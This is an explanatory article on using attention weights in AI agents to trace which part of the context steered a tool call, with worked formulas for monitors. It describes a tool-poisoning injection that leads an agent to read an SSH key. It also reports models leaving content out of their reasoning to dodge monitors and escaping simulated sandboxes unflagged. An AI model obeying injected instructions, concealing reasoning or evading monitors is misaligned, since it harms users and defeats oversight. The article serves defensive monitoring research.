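# Can attention patterns serve as trustworthy runtime evidence of why an agent acted?

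## What it would mean for attention to show why an agent acted

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a mailbox, running a program or changing a file. The model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its output one token at a time. For each new token, it draws on the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier token a numerical weight. Whoever runs the model can record these weights. Several research groups have built monitors that use them to try to identify which part of an agent's input led to an action, and above all whether the action came from the user or from text that somebody else slipped in.

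### The agent loop and a poisoned tool

An agent runs in a loop. The model generates tokens that continue its context, meaning all the text it has to work from, including the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and whatever earlier steps added. Some of those tokens may form a tool call, structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) represent a run as a sequence of states, actions and observations, (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), and treat success or failure as a property of the whole sequence. Each action is still generated text, so asking why the agent took a step means asking why the model generated those tokens and not others.

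*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an agent that finds its tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard under which outside servers register tools. Each tool's name, parameters and description go directly into the model's context. A hostile server registers a harmless-looking tool whose description includes an instruction to read an SSH key, a secret file that lets its holder log in to other machines, before creating any directory. When the user asks for a new directory, the agent reads the key without ever calling the hostile tool. It uses ReadFile, a legitimate tool from a benign server.

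Prompt injection means placing text in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows someone other than its user. Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool's description. This case leaves little evidence in a record of calls. The record shows a request for a directory and then a ReadFile call. A careful reviewer might find that odd, since making a directory doesn't require a key, but nothing in the record connects the call to the hostile description.

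### How attention works

The model inside such an agent is a transformer. It represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the token's running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the current token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

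A single attention head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are matrices with one row per token. The head obtains them by multiplying the residual-stream vectors by three matrices that the model learned in training. A row of Q, the query, expresses what kind of information would be useful at the current token. A row of K, the key, expresses what kind of information an earlier token holds, and a row of V, the value, is the information the head will copy. The product QKᵀ contains one number for each pair of query and key, larger where they match better. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps these numbers from growing with the size of the vectors. Softmax then turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1. For the current token i and a token j at or before it, the result is

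aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

with m running over all tokens up to and including i. This aᵢⱼ is the attention weight. If three tokens have matches of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, their weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head adds up the three value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the sum by one more learned matrix and adds the outcome to the residual stream.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 attention weights for every pair of tokens, and the hostile description may be a hundred tokens long. To describe how much attention the whole description receives, an analyst has to combine these weights into an attention score, which is a single number for a span. A span is a continuous stretch of the context, such as a user request or a tool description.

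### Three questions in one "why"

Suppose the score for the hostile description is high when the model generates "ReadFile". What the operator has learned depends on what they mean by "why". They could be asking which span led the agent to read the key, what computation turned that span into a call, or what goal the agent was pursuing.

Attention weights bear directly only on the steering span, because the formula assigns each weight to a pair of tokens, and so a weight identifies a place in the context. It shows where a head took information from, but not what the value vector contained or what the feed-forward networks and later layers did with it. Two heads can put the same weight of 0.67 on the same token and copy different information from it.

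Attention patterns reveal even less about an agent's goals. A high weight on the hostile sentence is equally consistent with an agent that mistook the sentence for the user's wish, one that thought reading the key was a technical precondition, and one that wanted a pretext to open the file. To learn about intent, people have mostly turned to the chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it for the intent to misbehave, but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and that chains of thought may not stay monitorable.

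Even the steering question needs to be more specific for agents. Chaduvula and colleagues ask why the agent took this action now, relative to the alternatives open to it at that point. In the example, one alternative was to call the tool that makes directories. An answer should also distinguish the choice of ReadFile from the choice of file, because the tool's name and the path can come from different spans.

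### Causal influence

To say that a span steered an action is to say something about what would have happened without it. Write C for the context, S for a span in it and a for the tool call. The model assigns the call a probability P(a | C), the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The causal influence of the span is then

P(a | C) − P(a | C without S)

or the same difference with S altered instead of removed. Take some invented numbers. With the full context the model calls ReadFile on the key with probability 0.90. Without the hostile description the figure drops to 0.01, so the description has an influence of 0.89. Without the user's request it drops to 0.30, because the hostile sentence applies only when somebody wants a directory, and the request has an influence of 0.60. Without ReadFile's own description the agent does not know of the tool, and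 the probability falls to almost nothing.

These influences add up to far more than 1 because the call needed all three spans at once. The weights in one row of an attention matrix must add up to exactly 1, so attention is always divided into shares, while causal influence need not be. An attention score might still rank the spans correctly, but it cannot be read as the percentage of the action that a span "caused".

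In these numbers, ReadFile's harmless description mattered as much as the hostile one, so influence alone does not establish that a description is malicious. To make that judgment, a monitor also needs a rule about which spans may influence which calls. Wang and colleagues adopt a strict rule that only the user's query and the called tool's own description should influence a call. That rule flags the hostile tool, but it would also flag a harmless tool whose description advises listing a directory before writing to it.

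The definition also leaves open the method of measurement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks tests of explanation faithfulness down into the comparisons they make, how they assess the model's response and how they combine the results. It shows that criteria which differ in these choices can rank the same explanations differently. In the SSH key example, a tester has to decide whether to delete the hostile sentence or replace it with a neutral one, whether to track the tool's name or the entire call, and how to average over repeated runs. Two careful testers could make different choices and so disagree about which span mattered most.

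### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what influenced the model, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), the standard source for this distinction, calls conflating the two dangerous and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. This mistake is easy to make in the SSH example. A heat map that highlights the sentence about the key would seem to a reviewer to settle why the agent made the call. It would be just as convincing if the model had instead acted on a second poisoned document earlier in the context, and the highlighted sentence had merely resembled the call.

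Even careful researchers have conflated faithfulness with plausibility. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) addressed a 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. They studied recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and required a faithful weight to reflect the true reasoning behind the decision. To make this requirement precise, they imagined an oracle that sorts words into relevant and irrelevant as a human reader would. Weights that agree with this oracle are plausible, but they may not be faithful, because the model may have used words that no human would pick.

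Faithfulness requires a check that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) illustrates this with an older finding that some explanation methods give the same output after the model's weights are randomised, so they cannot be explaining the model. For attention, the corresponding check is to predict from the attention scores what will happen when a span is removed, then remove it and see whether the prediction holds. The result is a matter of degree, and every version of the check rests on its own assumptions. For that reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

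OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that most practical purposes do not require faithfulness, only that an observation let a monitor identify some property of the model's actions, such as that they will cause harm. Similarly, Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between attention and tool choice and use it as a practical signal, without requiring that it be fully causal. This position is reasonable for stopping a bad tool call. It is weaker when the output is an accusation against a particular tool and its author, because that is a causal claim and correlation does not prove it.

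### Before the call and after it

Some evidence is available before the model generates any of the call. Once the model has processed the context, an operator can record the attention weights within it and, if something looks suspicious, remove the description, ask the user or decline to go on. But this evidence concerns the context and reveals little about the action, because a poisoned description often has no effect. Wang and colleagues tested models on contexts that contained one. In the cases they kept, Qwen3-8b, a small open model, produced 744 normal calls and 68 poisoned ones, while Phi-4 produced 204 and 676. A monitor that raised the alarm at every poisoned context would have been wrong about the action in most of Qwen's cases and right in most of Phi's.

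Evidence from the call itself consists of the attention weights from the call's tokens to each span. It concerns that specific action, but it comes later, once the model has written the call. A tool call has no effect until the surrounding software runs it, so the monitor can still block the call if the software waits for the monitor to finish. Wang and colleagues report processing times below one second. If the software does not wait, the same evidence can support a later review or an alert, which might limit the damage.

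Some uses need stronger evidence than others. The *Technical primer* (2026) from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review. If a safeguard blocks a request by mistake, the user has to repeat it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) treats investigating incidents as a separate task from monitoring during operation. An investigator works after the harm is done and has time to rerun the model with spans removed, but somebody may lose a contract over the answer. An attention score that is good enough to hold a call for a minute may only be a lead in an investigation.

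### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor that scores calls raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the fraction of poisoned calls that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of normal calls that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the chance that a random poisoned call scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

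The usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on how common attacks are, but none of these figures does. Consider a monitor with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On the 812 Qwen3-8b calls just mentioned, where one in twelve was poisoned, it would catch about 65 attacks and raise about 7 false alarms. On 100,000 calls of which 10 were poisoned, it would catch 9 or 10 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

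Detection figures also don't show whether the monitor identified the poisoned tool. Wang and colleagues measure this separately, as the share of correctly detected attacks in which it did. Even perfect results on both measures would not prove that the scores follow causal influence, since a hostile description may draw attention simply because it is unusual text.

### Why internal evidence is wanted now

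Until recently, the obvious place to look for an agent's reasons was what it wrote. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to have a second language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. Chains of thought have been useful evidence, though Chaduvula and colleagues call them self-reported and note that they can diverge from what drove the behaviour. They are also becoming less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace the chain of thought as a source of evidence.

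According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* ("AI has learned mental arithmetic and can dodge monitors too?", 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue because better pretraining improves reasoning without written steps, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes.

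A monitor that sees only an agent's actions can still miss misbehavior. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, under such a monitor. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of the runs where it didn't refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs. The monitor flagged almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

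Results like these explain the interest in signals from inside the model. Attention weights are among the easiest of these to obtain for a company that runs its own model or a researcher with an open one, but a customer who uses a proprietary model over the internet usually cannot get them. How much they would add depends on which kind of "why" is being asked. They are relevant to the SSH key case, because a span from outside misled the agent. In the sandbox tests, the researchers had told the models to escape, so even a perfect account of which span steered each command would have led back to that instruction.

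## Recording attention and turning it into a score for each part of the context

To score the hostile description in the SSH key example, an operator must obtain the attention weights, decide which tokens belong to which span, choose which generated tokens to read from, combine the heads and layers, handle tokens that draw attention for no useful reason, and add up the attention over the span. Each step offers several reasonable options, and the choice can change which span scores highest.

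### Why fast attention code does not keep the weights

The direct way to compute attention, called eager attention, is to write out the whole matrix of weights and then apply it to the value vectors. The matrix has an entry for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of the context quadruples its size. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) puts the matrices for a single layer with 32 heads at about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes for 16,000 to 32,000.

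Most serving software avoids this with FlashAttention, which produces the same output without storing the full matrix. It processes the keys in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the processor chip. The match between the current token i and an earlier token j is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d. For each current token, the code tracks the largest match so far, m; the running sum ℓ of exp(sᵢⱼ − m); and a running sum of the value vectors, weighted by the same exponentials. If a new block contains a larger match, the code rescales both sums. After the last block, it divides the sum of value vectors by ℓ to get the output.

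The attention weight of token j is exp(sᵢⱼ − m)/ℓ, with the final values of m and ℓ. The code has those values only after the last block, and by then it has discarded the matches from all the earlier blocks. Code of this kind is the default in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that many companies use to serve models (Blum, Silberstein and David, *OrigaMI*, 2026). In a test on GPT-2 medium, a small early model, it cut traffic to the processor's main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. Few operators would give up that reduction on every request to run a monitor.

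*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reports that going back to eager attention raised peak memory from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB with 2,048 tokens of input. This is about what one would expect, because a model with 1,024 heads has about 4.3 billion attention weights at that length, which take up 8.6 GB at two bytes each. At 16,000 tokens, a normal length for an agent's context, the weights would take up more than 500 GB, while the graphics processor that Wang and colleagues used for their monitor has 80 GB. This memory use also limits research. Kawasaki and Lee lacked the memory to run more than two parts of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and ended up with 51 samples.

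Running time seems to matter less. *VisConf* (2026) compared eager attention with FlashAttention-2 on a small model that handles images and text, replaying the same stored answers through both. The running times were practically equal with 8 or 16 answers per question, but eager attention took 1.18 times as long with 32.

### Cheaper ways to obtain the numbers

To explain one tool call, an operator needs only the rows of the matrix that belong to the call's tokens. FlashAttention makes these easy to recompute because it saves m + log ℓ for every row. A second program can take the query and key for any pair of tokens, recompute their match sᵢⱼ and get the exact weight as exp(sᵢⱼ − (m + log ℓ)). For a call of 50 tokens in a context of 16,000, the rows from all 1,024 heads take about 1.6 GB, or 33 MB per token. Kawasaki and Lee's detectors read only the last token of the prompt, so they suggest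 extracting only that token's rows, but leave this for future work.

An operator who knows the spans in advance can avoid storing weights altogether. Volodichev and colleagues prove that the FlashAttention pass can accumulate any sum of the form

Fᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ)^α g(i, j, sᵢⱼ)

where α is a positive whole number and g is a function fixed beforehand. If g is 1 for tokens inside a span and 0 elsewhere, then α = 1 gives the span's total attention in that head, and α = 2 gives the total of its squared weights. They tested the idea on the statistics behind five published detectors of unsupported answers. On Qwen3-8B, collecting these from every head added 16% to the processing time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. For one long sample, eager attention added 2.1 GiB of memory, and their method 23 MiB. Their code processes a finished response in one go and cannot yet keep up token by token. That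 would still suit a monitor that holds a complete tool call before letting it run.

Blum and colleagues instead export only the weights above a threshold τ. The weights in a row sum to 1, so with τ = 0.01 at most 100 per row are exported, however long the context. On Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000 tokens of input, exporting weights this way lowered throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing them. However, the threshold can exclude text that receives substantial attention in total. If each token of a 200-token description receives a weight of 0.001, the description takes up a fifth of a head's attention, but with τ = 0.01 none of those weights would be recorded.

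A model can also use eager attention in only some layers. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses it in the layers that connect text to images, keeps FlashAttention for the others, and stores the weights as 16-bit numbers to halve memory use.

### Closed models and hybrid models

Customers of a proprietary model can't use these methods, because they receive only text and so have no queries or keys from which to recompute the weights. They can instead use a proxy, a smaller open model that reads the same context and the finished output. Volodichev and colleagues use proxies to check whether a document supports an answer, which doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. A proxy is much weaker evidence of why an agent acted, because its attention shows which spans the proxy drew on, and the agent's model may have drawn on others. The company that owns the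 model could run the monitor itself, which is the main use Wang and colleagues have in mind, but customers would then have to rely on the company's account of its own product.

Even an open model may not have attention weights in every layer. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a hybrid model that uses full attention in only ten of its 40 layers (3, 7, 11 and so on up to 39). In such models, the remaining layers typically use linear attention, which replaces the growing list of keys and values with a matrix S of fixed size. In the simplest version, the layer adds kⱼᵀvⱼ to S for each token j and computes its output for token i as qᵢS. This expands to Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)vⱼ, so an analyst can still work out a coefficient for each earlier token. But these coefficients can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they can't be read as shares of attention.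 More elaborate versions also shrink or overwrite parts of S as they process tokens, which makes an early token's coefficient depend on everything that came after it.

A monitor that reads only the full-attention layers can therefore credit the wrong span. For example, if a linear layer carries information from the hostile description to the last token of the user's request, and a later full-attention layer retrieves it there, the record will show attention to the request. A related problem affects models in which some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. In those layers, a span outside the window has a weight of zero, however much it matters in other layers. A report on either kind of model should list the layers it covers.

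### Mapping tokens to spans and their providers

Attention weights refer to token positions, but an operator wants to know about tools, documents and people. Wang and colleagues divide the context into the user's query, one span for each tool's description and parameters, and one span for each earlier tool result. They find each span by pattern matching and convert its character positions into a range of tokens.

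This conversion is a common source of errors, because tokens don't always end where words or fields do. Kawasaki and Lee found that the public code of Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector from 2025, placed span boundaries wrongly for some models. Searching for text may also mark the wrong copy if a hostile description repeats the user's request word for word. Gupta and Tembey avoid the search by building each prompt from a fixed template and recording where every field starts and ends. They then turn the marked tokens back into text to check that they marked the right passage. An operator who assembles the agent's context can do the same with little extra work.

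Another choice is how large to make the spans. A whole tool description is convenient because a single provider is responsible for it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, argue that spans this large mix a short malicious instruction with the harmless text around it. They instead keep a score for every token, use a trained detector to find the start and end of the instruction, and then look up its provider in a map from token positions to sources. A reviewer then has a sentence to read instead of a page, but the detector needs training examples in which someone has marked the instruction.

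Some tokens, such as the markers that separate messages, belong to no span but can receive a large part of the attention. Rescaling the remaining scores to add up to 1 then makes every span look more important than it was.

### Choosing the generated tokens to read from

A monitor that runs before the agent writes anything can use the attention from the last token of the prompt, as Attention Tracker does. By then, the model has processed the entire context. But it may write several sentences, or a long chain of thought, before it names a tool, so this one row of attention weights gives little information about that later choice.

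A monitor that waits for the tool call can read attention from the call's own tokens. Wang and colleagues divide these tokens into two groups. The first runs from the start of the output, after any chain of thought, through the tool's name, and is used to trace the choice of tool. The second contains the argument values, such as a file path, and is used to trace where the data came from. They separate the groups because models often copy arguments directly from the context, which produces strong, concentrated attention, while choosing a tool produces weaker, more scattered attention. When they treated the call as a single group, average precision on Qwen3-8b fell by 7%. Average precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are real, averaged over its possible thresholds.

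A token's attention row shows what the model drew on to build that token's vector, which the model uses to predict the next token. The row most directly relevant to the first token of "ReadFile" is therefore the row of the token just before it. Reading from the start of the output includes that row. Reading only the tokens of a file path omits the row used to predict the path's first token and includes the row used to predict whatever follows the path. This hardly matters for a long path, but it can matter for an argument as short as one token.

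Gao and colleagues also read only the final call and leave out the reasoning before it. This keeps the matrix small and works when a provider hides the chain of thought. But if the agent copied the hostile instruction into its reasoning and then acted on the copy, the strongest attention may go to the copy rather than the original.

### Combining heads and layers

The simplest way to turn many matrices into one is a plain average. With L layers, H heads in each, and aᵢⱼ⁽ˡʰ⁾ for the weight in head h of layer l,

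āᵢⱼ = (1/LH) Σₗ Σₕ aᵢⱼ⁽ˡʰ⁾

The plain average has no settings to tune and requires no training examples, so it is hard to manipulate in favour of a desired result. But it dilutes strong attention from individual heads. If one head out of 1,024 gives a token 0.8 and the others each give it 0.001, the average is less than 0.002, even if that one head carried the information that mattered.

#### Weighting by depth

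Heads in different layers tend to do different work. Wang and colleagues summarise earlier research as finding mostly grammar and nearby words in the lower layers, meaning and inference in the middle, and task-specific work and copying towards the end. They therefore give the middle layers more weight:

Aᵢⱼ = Σₗ wₗ · (1/H) Σₕ aᵢⱼ⁽ˡʰ⁾, with wₗ proportional to exp(−(l − μ)²/2σ²)

The weights follow a bell curve that peaks at layer μ, with a width set by σ. Wang and colleagues place the peak at L/2. Gao and colleagues tried several positions and place it at 2L/3. Peaks in the shallow layers produced many false alarms, while peaks deeper than 2L/3 produced fewer but located the instruction less accurately. These results support 2L/3 for their detector and test cases, but other models may well need a different value.

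#### Selecting heads

Another answer to dilution is to use only the heads that respond to the thing of interest. For each head, Attention Tracker computes the attention to the user's instruction divided by the attention to the instruction and the external data together. Kawasaki and Lee give its rule for choosing heads as

(μ_benign − kσ_benign) − (μ_attack + kσ_attack) > 0

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of this ratio over a set of examples, and k is usually 4. A head qualifies only if its focus on the instruction drops sharply in the attack examples. Gupta and Tembey applied the rule with 30 normal sentences and 30 artificial injections, and it selected 19 heads in Qwen3.6 and 12 in a Gemma model. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) instead looks for heads that give much attention to a passage known to be relevant, and uses those to follow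 how an agent draws on its memory at each step. Other methods learn a coefficient for every head.

Wang and colleagues decided against selecting heads for two reasons. Someone would have to find the heads again after any change to the model, even a little further training, and an attack might work through heads that nobody selected. Selecting heads also weakens attention as evidence of why an agent acted. Heads chosen because they separate attacks from normal inputs are useful for detection, but the model may have chosen its tool through other heads.

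The score also depends on whether you average across heads before or after taking the ratio. Suppose one head gives 0.02 to the user's request and 0.02 to the external data, and a second gives 0.10 and 0.70. The request's share of the attention on the two spans is 0.50 in the first head and 0.125 in the second, which average to 0.31. Averaging the weights first and then taking the ratio gives 0.14. The first method counts both heads equally, while the second counts a head more when it puts more attention on the two spans.

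#### Attention rollout

Averages look at each layer separately, but information can reach the call in stages. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, follows these indirect routes by multiplying the layers' matrices together. If Aₗ is the matrix of layer l averaged over its heads and I is the identity matrix, then

Rₗ = (½Aₗ + ½I) Rₗ₋₁, starting from R₀ = I

The identity matrix represents the residual stream, and the halves assume that it matters as much as the output of attention.

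A two-layer model might process three tokens: a hostile instruction, a line break after it, and the start of a tool call. In layer 1, the line break places 0.9 of its attention on the instruction and 0.1 on itself, while the call attends only to itself. In layer 2, the call places 0.8 of its attention on the line break and 0.2 on itself. The plain average gives the instruction a score of 0 because the call never attends to it directly. Rollout halves the 0.8 and 0.9 weights and multiplies the results, so the instruction's score is 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18.

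Rollout captures this route, but it needs the rows of all the tokens in between, so an operator cannot save memory by recording only the call's rows. In a hybrid model, the chain breaks at every layer without attention weights. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and its equal halves are a convention that nobody has checked in the model at hand. Wang and colleagues tried rollout and found that it tended to hide the anomalies they were looking for, although they give no figures for the comparison.

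#### Weighting by the value vector

An attention weight shows how much of a value vector the head copies, but the vector itself can be long or short. Multiplying the weight by the length of what the head adds to the residual stream gives

nᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ ‖vⱼW‖

where W is the learned matrix that the head applies to its output. If a line break has a weight of 0.60 and a vector of length 0.05, it scores 0.03. An instruction with a weight of 0.08 and a vector of length 2 scores 0.16, so the ranking reverses. The value vectors are already in the model's cache, so the extra cost is modest. This score still ignores direction, and two long vectors can cancel each other out. Wang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both build their scores from the weights alone.

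### Attention sinks

Softmax makes each row of attention weights add up to 1, so a head must assign attention even when nothing in the context is relevant. That attention often goes to the first token or to a separator such as a line break. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it draws much attention in most contexts but contributes little to the output. Sinks are still useful to the model. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a method that deliberately keeps a few of them in the cache because they stabilise generation over long texts.

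Sinks can seriously distort a score. If a sink with a weight of 0.60 lies inside the first tool's description, that tool appears to be behind almost every action. An analyst can leave out the first token and the separators by hand, which is transparent but misses sinks in unexpected places. Weighting by the value vector reduces the problem where the sink's vector is short. The remaining option is a filter that finds sinks from their pattern of attention.

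Wang and colleagues use a filter with two stages. They first list the 80 tokens that receive the most attention in total. For each of these, they then measure how evenly the attention arrives. If Pᵢ is the share that comes from row i, and there are N rows, the normalised entropy is

−Σᵢ Pᵢ log Pᵢ / log N

This entropy is 1 if every row contributes equally and 0 if all the attention comes from one row. The filter sets a token's weights to zero if its entropy exceeds 0.85. With four rows, a token that receives 0.30 attention from each has an entropy of 1, so the filter removes it. A token that receives 0.90 from one row and 0.02 from each of the others has an entropy of about 0.22, so the filter keeps it.

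Text that really influences the call can also receive even attention. A hostile instruction that governs the entire call might receive attention of 0.09, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.07 from the call's four tokens. Its entropy is 0.997, so the filter would delete it if it was among the 80, which is quite likely in a context of a few hundred tokens.

Tests by Wang and colleagues show that filtering is necessary but risky. Without a filter, average precision on Qwen3-8b fell by 36% and AUROC by 19%. A simpler filter that removed tokens based only on their total attention caused the same 36% drop on that model, probably because it removed important tokens along with the sinks, though it did almost no harm on two other models. The full filter was much more stable, with similar results for lists of 25 to 200 tokens.

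Gao and colleagues keep sinks in the data and train their detector to ignore them. In training, they treat a token outside the marked instruction as a sink if its average attention exceeds 10/T, where T is the number of tokens in the context, and they give mistakes on such tokens three times the usual weight. In a context of 2,000 tokens, the threshold is 0.005. This step cut false alarms from 41.7% of harmless cases to 5.6%, while the share of attacks caught fell only from 94.6% to 92.7%, which is an excellent trade for a monitor.

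### Adding up over a span

The last step combines each span's token scores into one number. For example, two different spans might each explain a call. One is a harmless tool description of 200 tokens, each with a weight of 0.001. The other is a hostile instruction of 2 tokens, each with a weight of 0.08.

| Rule | Description (200 tokens at 0.001) | Instruction (2 tokens at 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
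| Sum of the weights | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Average weight | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Sum of the squared weights | 0.0002 | 0.0128 |
| Sum of the weights above 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 |

Summing the attention weights gives the harmless description a higher score than the instruction. Squaring the weights before summing gives the instruction a score 64 times as high as the description's, even though the model and its attention weights are the same.

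The plain sum is easy to interpret as the share of attention that the span received, but it favours long spans. Wang and colleagues argue that an attention matrix contains many tiny weights that are individually meaningless but add up to a misleading total. They borrow squaring from signal processing, where engineers use it to measure a signal's energy and make the signal stand out from noise. When they used a plain sum instead, detection became worse on every model they tested.

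That is good evidence for squaring the weights in the case they studied, where an attacker has written an explicit instruction into a description. Squaring favours concentrated attention, which a short command tends to attract. But an agent might act on the overall message of a long report, with a little attention on each of several hundred tokens. Squared weights would understate the report's role, and a plain sum might measure it more accurately.

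Squared scores also depend on details unrelated to influence. If another model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the same instruction into 4 tokens with 0.04 each, the plain sum remains 0.16, but the sum of squares halves to 0.0064. The order of squaring and averaging also changes the score. If one head gives a token 0.16 and another gives it 0, averaging first yields 0.0064, while squaring first yields 0.0128. Wang and colleagues combine the layers before they square, so their score cannot be reproduced from the squared totals that Volodichev and colleagues can collect inside each head. An operator who wants that score has to keep or recompute the weights.

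### Reporting the choices with the score

An attention score thus depends on the analyst's choices as well as on the model. A statement such as "the description scored 0.20" has little meaning without those choices, and published accounts don't always make them clear. Kawasaki and Lee point out that the formula in the original description of Attention Tracker differs from the one in its authors' public code. Gao and colleagues give the width σ of their bell curve as 2 in their explanation of the method and as L/6 in their experimental settings. On a model with 36 layers, the five layers around the peak would carry about 79% of the total weight with σ = 2 and about 33% with σ = L/6.

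Anyone who offers an attention score as evidence should therefore state the model's version, the layers and heads covered, the span boundaries, the generated tokens read, the sink filter with its thresholds, and the rule for adding up the weights. Gupta and Tembey come close to this in their experiments. Their software records the model revision, the selected layers or heads, the name of each score, and digital fingerprints of the inputs, so that later changes to any of these can be detected. Saving the exact context and the call also helps, and takes far less space than saving the attention weights. With these and the same version of the model, a sceptical reader can recompute the score under a different rule and check whether the same span still ranks first.

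## Why a large attention weight can go with a small effect

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. So even with a single head and three tokens, the token with the most attention can make the action it seems to explain less likely.

### One head and three tokens

The model scores every possible next token by comparing the final residual-stream vector with a learned vector for that token. Subtracting the learned vector for "CreateDirectory" from the one for "ReadFile" gives a direction, u. A head that adds to the residual stream along u raises the score of ReadFile relative to CreateDirectory, at least if each tool name is a single token and no later layer interferes.

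For each token j, the part of the value vector that lies along u, after the head's output matrix, is a single number, the projected value vⱼ. With attention weights aⱼ, the head's output along u is

o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

and aⱼvⱼ is the contribution of token j. Suppose the head attends to a line break with a weight of 0.70, to "directory" in the user's request with 0.25, and to "key" in the hostile tool description with 0.05. The projected values, which are invented like the weights, are 0.2, 0.1 and 4.0. Then

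o = 0.14 + 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.365

and "key" supplies more than half of the output with a twentieth of the attention.

A contribution is a part of a sum. Causal influence is about something else, namely what the output would have been without the token. To find out, an analyst can mask the token, which means setting its match with the query to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes 0, and the other weights grow until they add up to 1 again. The exponentials of the other tokens stay as they were, but their total shrinks by a factor of 1 − aⱼ, so each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − aⱼ). The new output is (o − aⱼvⱼ)/(1 − aⱼ), and subtracting the old one gives

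change = aⱼ/(1 − aⱼ) · (o − vⱼ)

This formula comes from engineering. A model keeps the keys and values of its context in a cache, and people who want to shrink the cache need to know which tokens it can lose. *CAOTE* (2025) scores tokens with the formula, and Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, prove that it is exact for one head at one step. For the three tokens it gives:

| Token | Weight | Projected value | Contribution | Output after masking | Change |
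|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.140 | 0.750 | +0.385 |
| "directory" | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.453 | +0.088 |
| "key" | 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.200 | 0.174 | −0.191 |

The line break has the largest attention weight, followed by "directory" and then "key". The largest contribution comes from "key", followed by the line break and then "directory". Masking the line break has the largest effect, followed by masking "key" and then "directory". The signs of the masking effects matter even more than the order. Masking "key" lowers the output, so "key" supported the call to ReadFile. The line break, the most-attended token, was reducing the output, which doubles when it is masked.

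Masking the line break raises the head's output, even though the line break contributed a positive 0.14, because it took up 70% of the attention. The head would otherwise have given that attention to tokens with an average projected value of 0.75. The change from masking a token always equals its weight times the difference between the average projected value the head would have copied instead and the token's own, here 0.70 × (0.75 − 0.20) = 0.385. A heat map of this head would highlight the line break, which makes it look like the reason for the call, but removing it would make the call more likely.

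### Masking a token and zeroing its weight

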